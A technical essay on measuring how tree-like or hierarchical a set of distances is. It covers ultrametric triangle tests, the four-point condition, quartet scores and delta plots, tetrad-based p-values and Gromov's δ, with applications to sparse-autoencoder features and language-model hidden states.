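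Murtagh deliberately counts equilateral triangles as ultrametric because he considers them an important case. But *Hilbert Space Becomes Ultrametric in the High Dimensional Limit* also reports them separately from isosceles triangles with a small base, and a test for hierarchy needs to distinguish the two.

Zubarev (2026), in *Ultrametricity of Energy Minimum Configurations of RNA Secondary Structures*, makes the split with two thresholds, $\varepsilon$ and a larger $\delta$. A triangle counts as nontrivially ultrametric if

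$$\frac{d_{\max} - d_{\text{med}}}{d_{\text{med}}} \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{d_{\text{med}} - d_{\min}}{d_{\text{med}}} > \delta .$$

The first condition requires the two long sides to be nearly equal, and the second requires the base to be clearly shorter. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $\delta = 0.15$, two of the ten triangles in the five-point example meet both conditions. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 increases that to eight, so the percentage of qualifying triangles is hard to interpret without the thresholds.

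Averages can also mislead. In 1996 Higgs tested RNA folds by dividing the mean gap in real triangles by the mean gap in triples drawn at random from the same distances. He took a ratio below 1 as a sign of ultrametricity. Zubarev objects that this ratio cannot distinguish trivial from nontrivial cases. The ratio can also exceed 1 when most triangles satisfy the ultrametric condition exactly, if the few that fail have very large gaps.

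### How physicists tested spin glasses

Physicists faced the same problem with spin glasses, which are magnets made of many spins that each point up or down. Random couplings make some pairs of spins favour the same direction and others opposite directions. At low temperature a spin glass can settle into many different states, and the distance between two states depends on how many spins differ. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model every spin interacts with every other, and theory shows that the states become ultrametric as the number of spins grows. Researchers could test their methods on this model because they knew the answer. They wanted to know whether the states also become ultrametric in three-dimensional models where only neighbouring spins interact.

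Hed, Young and Domany (2004), in *Lack of Ultrametricity in the Low-Temperature phase of 3D Ising Spin Glasses*, simulated both models. Most randomly chosen triples were useless because all three states came from the same tight group and formed nearly equilateral triangles. So they clustered the states by average linkage and drew one state from each of the two halves of the largest group, $\mu$ and $\nu$, and one from the second-largest group, $\rho$. They used the clustering only to choose triples and scored each one on its original distances:

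$$K = \frac{|d_{\mu\rho} - d_{\nu\rho}|}{d_{\mu\nu}}$$

The score lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 in an ultrametric space. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, the mean score fell from 0.346 with 128 spins to 0.182 with 1,024. In the three-dimensional model, it fell only from 0.576 with 125 spins to 0.502 with 512, and Hed and colleagues concluded that it would level off above zero.

The choice of triples mattered a lot. Flipping every spin gives a mirror-image state with the same energy, so the states form two mirrored trees. Hed and colleagues drew all three states from one of them. Without this restriction, most of the decline in the mean for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model disappeared, and it fell only from 0.405 with 128 spins to 0.345 with 1,024.

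Katzgraber and Hartmann (2008), in *Ultrametricity and clustering of states in spin glasses*, found a remaining weakness in $K$, which is that random strings of bits also pass. Suppose the distance between two strings is the fraction of bits that differ. In random triples of 100-bit strings, the gap between the two longest distances averages about 9% of the shortest. With 10,000 bits it is under 1%, because all the distances approach one half. Katzgraber and Hartmann therefore divided by the width of the distribution of distances, $\rho(d)$:

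$$K = \frac{d_{\max} - d_{\text{med}}}{\rho(d)}$$

For random strings, the gap and the width shrink together as the strings get longer, so the average score stays near 0.85 if the width is the standard deviation. The five textbook points have a mean gap of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 1.30, which gives a score of 0.20.

They applied the new score to spins on a ring, in a model whose interactions can be made to fade faster or slower with distance. If the states are ultrametric, the variance of $K$ should shrink toward zero as the system grows. Each doubling of the number of spins reduced the variance by about 24% in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model and by roughly 10% in two versions with shorter-range interactions. Neither random bit strings nor a lattice model expected to lack ultrametricity showed any sign of it.

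In a follow-up, *Ultrametric probe of the spin-glass state in a field*, Katzgraber, Jörg and colleagues (2012) added a weak random magnetic field. Doubling the system size then reduced the variance by about 9% in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model but by only 1% in one of the shorter-range versions, which is consistent with no change. Whether short-range models are ultrametric is still open. Vijay, Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Short-Range Vector Spin Glasses* that direct tests have reached opposing conclusions.

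Most of the evidence in these studies came from the trend with system size. That trend is hard to reproduce with learned features, because a larger network or SAE learns different features. The controls are easier to reproduce. An analyst can run the same code on points with a known hierarchy and on points without one, and check that the scores differ.

### What a pass or a failure shows

If most triangles have two nearly equal long sides and a clearly shorter base, the points form groups, and distances between groups are nearly uniform. But there may be only one level of grouping. For example, Murtagh generated two round clusters of 100 points each in 20,000 dimensions, with no subgroups inside them. In his sample, 74% of triangles were isosceles with a small base and 22% were equilateral. Those shares are close to the chances that three random points come from both clusters (75%) or from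 the same one (25%). If nearly all the passing triangles are equilateral, the result is not evidence of groups.

A failing triangle rules out an ultrametric but not a tree, since the points may include parents or leaves at different depths. It helps to record which points appear in the failing triangles, because if a few points appear in most of them, usually opposite the longest side, those points may be parents.

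Failures can also occur when two properties, such as gender and royalty, vary independently. *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians* (2025) shows that the parallelogram formed by *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen* in word embeddings can never be ultrametric. In any parallelogram, the squares of the two diagonals add up to twice the sum of the squares of two adjacent sides. The square of the longer diagonal is therefore at least the sum of the squares of those two sides, so the diagonal is longer than either side. The triangle it forms with them breaks the inequality.

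Triangles cannot distinguish this case from a tree with leaves at different depths, because any three distances that obey the triangle inequality fit some tree. For example, distances of 3, 4 and 5 fail the ultrametric test, but they are the path lengths between the leaves of a star with arms of length 1, 2 and 3. Ruling out every tree requires comparing at least four points at once.

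## Testing quadruples with the four-point condition

Four points can pair off in three ways, and each way gives a sum of two distances. If $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are these sums from largest to smallest, the four-point condition requires $S_1 = S_2$ for every four points in the set. A set of distances is a tree metric if and only if it meets this condition. Weisstein's *Four-Point Condition* traces this theorem to a 1971 paper by Peter Buneman.

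### Why two equal sums mean a tree

Suppose a and b attach to one end of an inner edge of length $m$, and c and d attach to the other end. Together, the paths from a to b and from c to d use each point's own arm once and don't cross the inner edge. Each of the other two pairings uses the same four arms but crosses the inner edge twice, so its sum of distances is $2m$ larger. The two largest sums are therefore equal, and all three are equal if $m$ is zero.

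The converse is harder to prove, and it goes through the ultrametric inequality. Roch (2012), in *Tree metrics*, picks a reference point $r$ and uses the Gromov product of $x$ and $y$, which (apart from a minus sign in his version) is

$$(x|y)_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,d(r,x) + d(r,y) - d(x,y)\,].$$

In a tree, this is the length that the path from $r$ to $x$ shares with the path from $r$ to $y$. Closely related points share a long path, so the product with a minus sign in front behaves like a distance. The ultrametric inequality for these negative products is

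$$(y|z)_r \ge \min\{(x|y)_r,\,(x|z)_r\}.$$

Doubling both sides and subtracting them from $d(r,x)+d(r,y)+d(r,z)$ gives

$$d(r,x) + d(y,z) \le \max\{d(r,z) + d(x,y),\; d(r,y) + d(x,z)\},$$

which is the four-point condition for $r$, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Every ultrametric comes from a rooted tree, so the negative products do too. Roch (2010), in *Tree-metric theorem*, turns that tree into one for the original distances by doubling its edges, adjusting the edge above each leaf, and attaching $r$ at the root.

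This construction needs only one reference point, $r$. If the distances obey the triangle inequality, an exact check only has to cover the quadruples that contain $r$. For a thousand points, that is 166 million quadruples out of 41 billion. The shortcut is risky with measured distances, because errors in the distances from $r$ affect every comparison.

The three sets of four points from the beginning give these sums:

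| | ab + cd | ac + bd | ad + bc | S1 − S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved tree | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Star | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Unit square | 2 | 2.83 | 2 | 0.83 |

The resolved tree and the star pass, but the square fails. Lengthening a's arm in the resolved tree from 1 to 5 adds 4 to all three sums, so the tree still passes. It would fail a triangle test, since the distances between a, b and c would be 6, 8 and 4.

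### The quartet score and the delta plot

As with triangles, measured distances call for a scale for the gap. One option is to report the largest gap in the whole set, which leads to Gromov's δ. Holland, Huber and colleagues (2002), in *δ Plots*, instead gave every quadruple a score of its own, to check whether evolutionary distances resemble a tree before anyone builds one. The quartet score is

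$$q = \frac{S_1 - S_2}{S_1 - S_3}.$$

It runs from 0 to 1. The resolved tree scores 0 and the unit square scores 1. (Biologists write this score as δ too, but it is not Gromov's δ.)

*Spatial Structure of Evolutionary Models of Dialects in Contact* explains the score with a drawing in which an arm connects each of the four points to a different corner of a rectangle. The rectangle's sides have lengths $(S_1-S_3)/2$ and $(S_1-S_2)/2$, so $q$ is the short side divided by the long side. In a tree, the short side has length zero and the rectangle reduces to the tree's inner edge. For the four corners of a unit square, all sides of the rectangle have length 0.414 and each arm has length 0.293.

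A delta plot is a histogram of the scores of all the quadruples. Holland and colleagues also ranked the points by the scores of the quadruples they belong to. The five points from the taxonomy textbook have five quadruples:

| Quadruple | S1 | S2 | S3 | Pairing with the smallest sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 8.4 | 8.0 | 3.6 | ab and cd | 0.08 |
| a, b, c, e | 9.1 | 8.8 | 6.3 | ab and ce | 0.11 |
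| a, b, d, e | 9.4 | 9.3 | 6.4 | ab and de | 0.03 |
| a, c, d, e | 9.7 | 9.2 | 7.7 | ae and cd | 0.25 |
| b, c, d, e | 9.5 | 9.4 | 7.6 | be and cd | 0.05 |

The mean score is 0.11. The averages for individual points range from 0.07 for b to 0.12 for c. All five pairings agree with a tree in which a is next to b and c is next to d.

### Finding a point that belongs to two branches

The averages by point can show which items don't fit a tree. Holland and colleagues simulated recombinant sequences, which combine stretches of DNA from two parents and so belong in two places on the tree. The method could identify a single recombinant from the distances alone if its parents were different enough and neither contributed far more of the sequence than the other. Removing the worst-ranked items also made the estimated trees more accurate.

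In a small example, a mixed point stands out when the mixture is even but not when one component dominates. If we add a point x to the resolved tree and set its distance to every other point to the average of that point's distances to a and c, then x is 2 from a and c and 3 from b and d. The quadruples that contain x score 0.33 or 0.5, and x's average score is 0.42, while the other points average 0.29 or 0.33. If x is instead 90% a and 10% c, its average score drops to 0.16, barely above the 0.15 of b, which is an ordinary leaf.

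The same numbers apply to a learned feature whose vector is a weighted average of two others, if the analyst uses squared Euclidean distance. Each squared distance from such a vector is smaller than the weighted average of the corresponding squared distances from the other two, always by the same constant. This constant does not affect the score because each of the three sums contains exactly one distance from that point, so it cancels when one sum is subtracted from another.

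For the same reason, adding a constant to every distance doesn't change the score. The score can therefore be 0 even when the distances break the triangle inequality. For example, subtracting 0.5 from every distance turns the distances 1, 1 and 2 between three points on a line into 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which violate the inequality. Scoring quadruples of different points wouldn't detect this, so the analyst has to check triangles separately. Multiplying every distance by a constant doesn't change the score either, because the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator. This makes scores comparable across embeddings with different scales.

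### What noise scores

If the six distances among four points are independent draws from the same distribution, the three sums are also independent and have the same distribution. The score depends only on where the middle sum falls between the largest (score 0) and the smallest (score 1). If the distribution of the sums is symmetric, the middle sum is as likely to be near the largest as near the smallest, so the average score is 0.5. Skewed distributions shift the average. If the sums have an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, the average is 0.61.

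For normally distributed sums, the histogram is nearly flat from 0 to 1, and about 9% of quadruples score below 0.1, so we should expect a few very tree-like quadruples in any data. If the data come from a real tree with small errors, the scores cluster near 0.

The score is least reliable near a star, where all three sums are almost equal and the denominator is close to zero. Suppose four equidistant features have measured sums of 4.01, 4.01 and 3.99. Their score is 0. An error of 0.02 in a single distance can change the sums to 4.01, 3.99 and 3.99, which raises the score to 1. The score is undefined if the three sums are exactly equal. *Spatial Structure of Evolutionary Models of Dialects in Contact* sets it to 0 in that case, which would make a dictionary of perfectly equidistant features look like an ideal tree.

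The remedy is to report the length of the inner edge along with the score. Bryant and Moulton (2002), in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Constructing the Refined Buneman tree*, give Buneman's formula for it, which is $(S_2 - S_3)/2$. It equals 2 in the resolved tree and 0 in the star. In the rectangle drawing it is the long side minus the short side, so it is also 0 for the square. Dividing both this length and the long side by the average distance in the set separates the cases:

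| Score | Inner edge | Long side of the rectangle | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Clearly above 0 | Clearly above 0 | Tree with grouping |
| Anything | Near 0 | Near 0 | Star, perhaps with noise |
| Near 1 | Near 0 | Clearly above 0 | Two groupings in conflict, as in a square |

Buneman also used the inner edge to build trees, which can turn out to be stars. His method keeps a division of the points into two groups only if every quadruple with two points in each group has a positive inner edge separating the two pairs (a similar check applies when a point is used twice). The shortest of these inner edges sets the length of the edge in the tree. For the exact square, the method keeps no division into pairs. For the square stretched by one percent, it keeps one, but the edge is only 0.01 long, while the sides are about 1. One bad quadruple can remove a real group, so the trees are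 often highly unresolved, according to Bryant and Moulton. The refined version averages the $n-3$ smallest values, but their algorithm for it takes time at most proportional to $n^6$, which is too slow for a large dictionary.

### Why a low average is not enough

Biologists have not agreed on what counts as a low score. Cherryh, Minh and Lanfear (2021), in *A test statistic to quantify treelikeness in phylogenetics*, found that earlier researchers had interpreted averages of 0.11 and 0.28 as significant conflict with a single tree, but 0.18 as tree-like.

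They also simulated DNA in which some species had acquired genetic material from others. With one such transfer among eight species, the average score rose steadily as the share of transferred DNA grew. In a larger tree of 32 species, it hardly changed with the number of transfers. The average was only 0.048 in one simulation with eight transfers. Cherryh and colleagues recommend delta plots for looking at data but not for measuring or testing tree-likeness.

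The layout of the larger tree explains much of this. Each transfer took place within a group of four species. If it left the distances to the other 28 species unchanged, it could affect only quadruples with at least three members from the same group. Those make up 904 of the 35,960 quadruples, or 2.5%, so even the worst possible scores for them would add only 0.025 to the average. In learned features, too, a tree-like average can hide many small clusters whose internal structure is not tree-like. The histogram and the averages by point show more, but a conflict this local can be hard to see there too.

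### Sampling quadruples

An SAE with 16,384 features has about $3 \times 10^{15}$ quadruples. Scoring them all at a million per second would take 95 years. The standard R function for delta plots, which Paradis describes in *Delta Plots*, goes through every quadruple, so doubling the number of points multiplies its running time by 16.

The simplest solution is random sampling, as with triples. Again, 10,000 independent draws are usually enough to estimate the average score to within 0.01, regardless of dictionary size. Per-feature averages need more draws. Getting about 100 quadruples for each of 16,384 features takes 409,600 draws in total, and each feature's average still has a standard error of up to about 0.03.

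Random quadruples mostly test the top of the tree. If the features come in families of 16, only about one in 180 contains two members of the same family. To test finer branches, the analyst can draw some points from a feature's near neighbours, or draw across chosen clusters. But picking close pairs makes $S_3$ small, which lowers the score even if the distances are noise, so the comparison data have to go through the same selection.

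Another common approach is to draw a small set of points and score every quadruple within it. *Global musical diversity is largely independent of linguistic and genetic histories* does this with samples of 50 societies, which contain 230,300 quadruples each. These provide less evidence than 230,300 independent quadruples would, because each society is in 18,424 of them. One society with unusual distances therefore distorts 8% of the scores.

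The standard error of the average is roughly $4s/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of points drawn and $s$ is the standard deviation, across points, of each point's true average score. With $k = 50$ and $s = 0.03$, it is 0.017. Treating the 230,300 scores as independent would give about 0.0006, which is nearly thirty times too small. A difference between two embeddings could then look highly significant even if it came from the choice of 50 points.

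It is safer to draw, say, twenty separate sets of 50 features and see how much their averages vary. The usual bootstrap is a poor substitute because it draws points with replacement, which produces duplicates. A quadruple with two copies of the same point always scores 0 if the other two points differ from it and from each other, because swapping the copies turns one of the two larger sums into the other.

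*Nearly Tight Bounds on Testing of Metric Properties* (Bao, Kannan and Waingarten, 2025) analyses a test that draws a random set of points and checks all the distances among them. The test always accepts a tree metric. If at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the distances would have to change to make one, it rejects with probability at least 2/3. It needs about $1/\varepsilon$ points, up to logarithmic factors, however large the full set is. But the test requires exact equality, so it would reject a true tree whose distances contain small errors.

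The pairing with the smallest sum is more robust, since small errors don't change it when the inner edge is long. *Strong Testability of Full Quartet Consistency with Polynomial Query Bounds* (Lin, 2026) gives a method for testing whether the pairings from all quadruples fit in one tree. Here $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of pairings that would have to change for them all to fit. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the method needs fewer than 70,000 quadruples for a set of any size.

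Lin's paper also restates a result that suggests a simpler check. The pairings fit one tree if and only if the pairings within every set of five points fit a tree. Five points contain five quadruples, each with three possible pairings, so there are 243 combinations, of which only 15 fit a tree. The textbook points have one of these 15. If the pairings were independent and random, about 6% of five-point sets would pass. However, quadruples from the same five points share distances, so the analyst should find the pass rate for noise by running the check on random distances.

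### Tests that give a p-value

None of these scores comes with a probability that a true tree would have produced it. *Spatial Structure of Evolutionary Models of Dialects in Contact* reports that no effective test is known for comparing two average quartet scores. Cherryh and colleagues obtained p-values by simulating DNA along a fitted tree and comparing the simulated data's scores with those of the real data. This method requires a model of how the data arose.

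Such a model exists for correlations. In a Gaussian latent tree, $-\log|\rho|$ is a tree metric, so the four-point condition becomes an equation between products of correlations. If a and b are on one side of the inner edge and c and d on the other, then $d_{ac} + d_{bd} = d_{ad} + d_{bc}$. With positive correlations this means

$$\rho_{ac}\,\rho_{bd} - \rho_{ad}\,\rho_{bc} = 0.$$

Statisticians call the left-hand side a tetrad (usually written with covariances) and have used it since Charles Spearman's work on general intelligence in 1904. *The correlation space of Gaussian latent tree models* (Shiers, Zwiernik and colleagues, 2015) uses such equations to test whether data are compatible with a given tree, or part of one, without fitting the tree first.

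In *Algebraic tests of general Gaussian latent tree models*, Leung and Drton (2018) extended the equations to trees with observed variables at internal nodes, which matters when parent features are among the points. They also built a test for the star, in which one hidden variable accounts for all the correlations and every tetrad is zero. The test estimates each tetrad from pairs of consecutive samples, divides it by its estimated standard error, and takes the largest absolute value. It then reweights the data with random numbers 1,000 times to estimate how large that value would be by chance.

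With 100 variables there are 7.8 million tetrads, so Leung and Drton tested a random 10,000 of them. In simulations with 250 samples from a true star, their test kept the false rejection rate near or below the chosen level for the levels that matter in practice. The standard likelihood ratio test rejected the true model far too often.

The hypothesis under test is the star, so a small p-value means only that one hidden variable does not explain the correlations. The features could still form a tree with groups, or a square, or no tree at all. To test a tree with groups, the analyst has to choose a specific tree using different data from those in the test. Leung and Drton describe how to extend their method to such trees but did not carry out the extension.

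The test also assumes that samples are independent and normally distributed, and that no correlation is exactly zero. SAE activations are far from normal, and neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent. Sturma, Drton and Leung (2022), in *Testing Many and Possibly Singular Polynomial Constraints*, introduce a successor test that averages over randomly chosen pairs of samples. It remains valid when correlations are at or near zero, and it can be applied to covariances from non-Gaussian distributions. In a simulation with 15 variables and 2,730 tetrads, its p-values were nearly uniform under a true star, as they should be. It still requires independent samples, so an analyst might take one token from each document.

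These tests need repeated observations of each feature, so they work on activations but not on decoder directions, which form a single fixed set of vectors. An SAE can process millions of documents, and with that much data even a tiny departure from a tree gives a small p-value. Judging whether the departure is large enough to matter still requires the quartet score and the inner edge length.

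## Measuring distance from a tree with Gromov's δ

The quartet score divides the gap between the two largest sums by a length from the same four points. Gromov's δ is the largest undivided gap over all quadruples in the set, so it has the same units as the distances. Mikhael Gromov introduced δ in 1987 to study infinite groups. If δ is 0, every quadruple fits a tree, and so does the whole set.

### Two definitions of the same number

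Gromov's definition uses the product $(x|y)_w$ from the proof of the four-point condition. For a base point $w$, this product is half of $d(w,x) + d(w,y) - d(x,y)$.

In a tree, the two smallest of the three products among $x$, $y$ and $z$ are always equal. In other data, the smallest can fall short of the next one, and δ is the largest shortfall over all choices of four points:

$$\delta = \max_{x,y,z,w}\big(\min\{(x|y)_w,\,(y|z)_w\} - (x|z)_w\big).$$

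The conversion from that proof turns the three products into the three sums, doubling the differences between them and reversing their order. The smallest product therefore corresponds to $S_1$ and the next smallest to $S_2$, so the shortfall is half of $S_1 - S_2$, and δ is half of the largest value of $S_1 - S_2$.

For the unit square with corner a as the base point, the products are 0.707, 0.707 and 0.293. The smallest falls short of the other two by 0.414, which is half the gap of 2.828 − 2. The largest gap among the five textbook points is 0.5, so their δ is half that, 0.25.

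Doubling every distance also doubles δ, so comparing two embeddings requires a common scale. Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings*, used relative δ, which divides by the diameter (the largest distance in the set):

$$\delta_{\text{rel}} = \frac{2\delta}{\text{diameter}}.$$

It is 0.586 for the unit square and 0.093 for the textbook points. Some papers leave out the 2, which halves every value.

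### Computing δ from one base point

A direct calculation checks every quadruple, so its running time grows as $n^4$. Khrulkov and colleagues fix one base point $w$ instead. They put the products of all pairs in a matrix $A$ and compute a second matrix,

$$(A \otimes A)_{ij} = \max_k \min\{A_{ik},\,A_{kj}\}.$$

If the distances fit a tree, no entry of this matrix exceeds the same entry of $A$. Otherwise, the largest excess is $\delta_w$, the largest shortfall with $w$ as the base. For 16,384 features, about $7 \times 10^{11}$ quadruples contain a given point. Checking those at a million per second would take eight and a half days, compared with 95 years for all quadruples. *Bridging Arbitrary and Tree Metrics via Differentiable Gromov Hyperbolicity* (Houedry, Martin-Baillon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best known exact method, which uses a fast version of this matrix product, still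 takes time proportional to $n^{3.69}$.

Khrulkov and colleagues write that δ does not depend on the base point. That holds for a tree, where δ is always 0, but in general the full δ can be up to twice $\delta_w$. To see why, take four points whose largest sum is $d(x,y) + d(z,t)$, and label them so that $(x|z)_w$ is the largest of the products from the other two pairings. The definition of $\delta_w$ then gives

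$$(x|y)_w \ge (y|z)_w - \delta_w \quad\text{and}\quad (z|t)_w \ge (x|t)_w - \delta_w .$$

Adding these and converting the products back to distances shows that half the gap between $S_1$ and $S_2$ is at most $2\delta_w$.

The unit square with its centre added reaches this limit. With the centre as the base point, $\delta_w$ is 0.207, half the true δ of 0.414. This could happen in practice, because an average vector is a natural choice of base point. Using several base points narrows the range for δ, which is at least the largest $\delta_w$ and at most twice the smallest. For the textbook points, $\delta_w$ is 0.20 with b as the base point and 0.25 with any of the others, so δ must be between 0.25 and 0.40.

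### Sampling and averaging

Sampling makes large sets manageable but tends to miss the maximum. Houedry and colleagues give the example of a large tree with four extra points far from the rest. Those four may determine δ, but a small random sample will rarely contain all of them. A random sample of 1,000 features from a dictionary of 16,384 would include any given four about once in 72,000 tries.

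The δ of a sample can therefore be too low but never too high. Relative δ can err in either direction, because the sample may also miss the largest distance. Averaging over many samples, as Khrulkov and colleagues do, reduces random variation but does not recover the maximum that the samples miss. Two embeddings should be compared using samples of the same size, since larger samples tend to contain quadruples that are further from tree-like.

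Houedry and colleagues found that estimates from small batches worked well on a variety of graphs. They also proved that such estimates approach the true δ if the distances are independent random numbers. Distances between learned features are not independent, because each feature appears in many of them.

One can instead average $(S_1 - S_2)/2$ over random quadruples. For Euclidean distances, 10,000 independent draws usually estimate this average to within 0.006 on the relative scale, if the analyst knows the diameter. The average is 0.14 for the textbook points, compared with a maximum of 0.25.

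Like the average quartet score, this average can hide a local failure. Suppose a thousand features fit a tree except for four that form a square, attached to the tree at its centre. Only 3,985 of the 41 billion quadruples have a gap, so the average is almost zero, but δ still reflects the square's full gap. Reporting both shows whether a large δ comes from a few features or from most of the set.

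### The largest possible values

Relative δ cannot exceed 1 if the distances obey the triangle inequality. Label four points so that $S_1 = d(a,c) + d(b,d)$. Going from a to c through b or through d cannot be shorter than going directly, so

$$2\,d(a,c) \le d(a,b) + d(b,c) + d(a,d) + d(d,c) = S_2 + S_3 \le 2S_2 .$$

Therefore $S_1 - S_2$ is at most $d(b,d)$, which is at most the diameter. Four equally spaced points on a circle reach a relative δ of 1 if distance is measured along the circle, so that neighbours are a quarter of the circumference apart and opposite points are half.

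Euclidean distances have a lower limit because they also obey Ptolemy's inequality:

$$d(a,c)\,d(b,d) \le d(a,b)\,d(c,d) + d(a,d)\,d(b,c).$$

Let $p$ and $q$ be the two distances in $S_1$, with $q$ the shorter, and let $D$ be the diameter. Each product on the right multiplies two distances whose sum is at most $S_2$, so it is at most $S_2^2/4$. This gives $pq \le S_2^2/2$, and therefore

$$S_1 - S_2 \le p + q - \sqrt{2pq}.$$

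If $q$ is at least $D/2$, the right-hand side increases with both $p$ and $q$, so its maximum is $(2 - \sqrt{2})D$, or about $0.586D$, when both equal $D$. If $q$ is less than $D/2$, the triangle inequality limits the gap to $q$, so the gap is less than $0.5D$. The bound of $(2 - \sqrt{2})D$ cannot be lowered, because the unit square has a relative δ of exactly $2 - \sqrt{2}$.

Squared Euclidean distances can break the triangle inequality, but their relative δ is still at most 1. If $S_2 = d(a,b) + d(c,d)$, the gap $S_1 - S_2$ equals $2(a-d)\cdot(b-c)$, which is at most $\|a-d\|^2 + \|b-c\|^2 = S_3$. Since $S_3 \le S_2$, the gap is at most $S_2$ and therefore at most half of $S_1$. Half of $S_1$ is the average of two squared distances, so it is at most the largest squared distance. The same limit applies to cosine distance, which is half the squared Euclidean distance between the vectors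 after they are scaled to unit length.

| Distance | Largest 2δ/diameter | Largest δ/diameter |
|---|---|---|
| Any that obeys the triangle inequality | 1 | 0.5 |
| Squared Euclidean, or cosine | 1 | 0.5 |
| Plain Euclidean | 0.586 | 0.293 |

So the same square has a relative δ of 0.586 with plain distances and 1 with squared distances. Published values are comparable only if they use the same kind of distance.

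### How researchers have read low values

Researchers who train neural networks often compute δ to decide whether to use hyperbolic space. In this curved space, volume grows exponentially with distance from any point, much as the number of nodes in a branching tree grows with depth. Trees fit into it with little distortion, even in few dimensions.

Khrulkov and colleagues computed relative δ from the Euclidean distances between features that three image networks produced on four datasets, and got values from 0.17 to 0.26. They compared these with 0 for a tree and 0.97 for points on a sphere, and concluded that the image data were strongly hyperbolic because the values were much closer to 0 than to 1.

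The sphere is a misleading comparison because its values approach 1 only when distances are measured along its surface. Euclidean distances give at most 0.586, so the image features are 29% to 44% of the way from a tree to that maximum. The calculation used a single base point, so the true values could be up to twice as high.

Later papers interpret δ the same way. *Geometry-aware Distance Measure for Diverse Hierarchical Structures in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2025) infers "a clear hierarchical structure" in image datasets from values close to 0. In *Lorentz Framework for Semantic Segmentation*, Hasan, Ahmed and Roy (2026) study networks that label every pixel of an image. They describe text embeddings of the labels as tree-like, with an average relative δ of about 0.3, and report values of 0.26 to 0.40 for one group of image models.

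They used the single-base method with Euclidean distances. This method gives a square a relative δ of 0.293 when the base point is its centre, so a value near 0.3 could come from even the least tree-like arrangement.

Hasan and colleagues also found that relative δ fell from 0.31 to 0.18 over four stages of the SegFormer network. They attribute the drop to more global, semantic features in the later stages. But the number of dimensions rose from 64 to 512 over the same stages, and relative δ falls as dimension increases even for random vectors.

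An experiment with a known hierarchy shows that a better match to a tree does not always lower δ. Sinha, Yamada and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Structured Representations with Hyperbolic Embeddings*, trained image networks with and without a reward for matching a tree of image classes. The reward was the correlation between path lengths in the tree and Euclidean distances between class averages. It had these effects on three datasets:

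| Dataset | Correlation with the class tree | Relative δ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.573 → 0.966 | 0.232 → 0.174 |
| CIFAR100 | 0.534 → 0.779 | 0.209 → 0.213 |
| ImageNet100 | 0.429 → 0.834 | 0.168 → 0.213 |

The correlation rose every time, but relative δ fell clearly on only one dataset and rose clearly on another. The two measures can give conflicting results because δ depends on the worst quadruple, while the correlation covers all pairs of class averages.

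A low δ is not enough to justify using hyperbolic space. In *Hyperbolic Graph Neural Networks Under the Microscope*, Naddeo, Linkerhägner and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict distances between the nodes of an exact tree. Hyperbolic networks did better than Euclidean ones when the number of dimensions was small, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers kept the same input tree and shuffled the target distances.

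### How to lower relative δ without a better tree

Adding a constant to every distance leaves each gap $S_1 - S_2$ unchanged but increases the diameter, so relative δ falls. In the unit square, adding 1 to every distance lowers relative δ from 0.586 to 0.343, and adding 10 lowers it to 0.073. The new distances fit a tree no better than the old ones, because the absolute errors are the same. The quartet score stays at 1.

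Relative δ also falls when each feature has a large component of its own. If every corner of the unit square gets an extra component of length 2, perpendicular to the square and to the other extra components, each squared distance between corners grows by 8. The squared sides become 9 and the squared diagonals 10. Relative δ falls from 1 to 0.2 for squared distances and from 0.586 to 0.103 for plain distances, because the original square now accounts for less of each distance. Random vectors in many dimensions have a low relative δ for much the same reason.

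A single outlier can also lower relative δ. Adding one point at distance 10 from every corner of the unit square raises the diameter to 10 and reduces relative δ to 0.083. It therefore helps to report the median distance along with the diameter, and to repeat the calculation without the most distant points.

### The Hyperbolicity Atlas

*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured δ in ten open-weight language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from four datasets on mathematics, code, commonsense and truthfulness. Each measurement used the vectors of all the tokens in one prompt at one layer as its points, so any tree would connect tokens rather than learned features. Yang and colleagues sampled 2,000 quadruples for each of the 818,904 measurements.

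For every combination of model and dataset, the median was lower at the last layer than in the middle layers. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the medians at the input ranged from 0.310 to 0.905, depending on the dataset. They were about 0.996 in the middle layers for all four datasets, then fell to between 0.549 and 0.676 at the last layer. Yang and colleagues interpret the drop as a change from distances that are far from a tree to more tree-like ones.

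However, the paper's formula cannot produce these values. The formula uses Euclidean distances and divides δ by the diameter without doubling, so no value can exceed 0.293. The middle-layer medians are more than three times that limit, and even the lowest median in the paper's tables, 0.310, is above it. Doubling δ would raise the limit only to 0.586, which the middle-layer medians would still exceed. Sampling cannot explain the excess, because the limit applies to each quadruple and therefore to any average or maximum over them.

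Yang and colleagues describe the middle layers as close to the upper end of the scale, which suggests that their calculation gives values from 0 to 1. The paper does not specify a calculation that would give this range for Euclidean distances. Until they clarify the calculation, the drop at the last layer is not evidence that the distances become either more or less tree-like.

They also caution that a low value does not prove that a model stores an explicit tree, and that the results are sensitive to the choice of distance, the scaling of the vectors, the prompt format and the sampling. Their comparison with a randomly initialised network covered only one architecture and two datasets. They recommend comparing models of the same family and size on the same data, and reporting results for several layers instead of only the last.

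### What a small δ guarantees

A small δ does guarantee that some tree approximates the distances, but the guarantee weakens as the set grows. Houedry and colleagues restate Gromov's theorem that, for $n$ points, there is a tree whose distances $d_T$ satisfy

$$d(x,y) - 2\delta\log_2(n-2) \;\le\; d_T(x,y) \;\le\; d(x,y).$$

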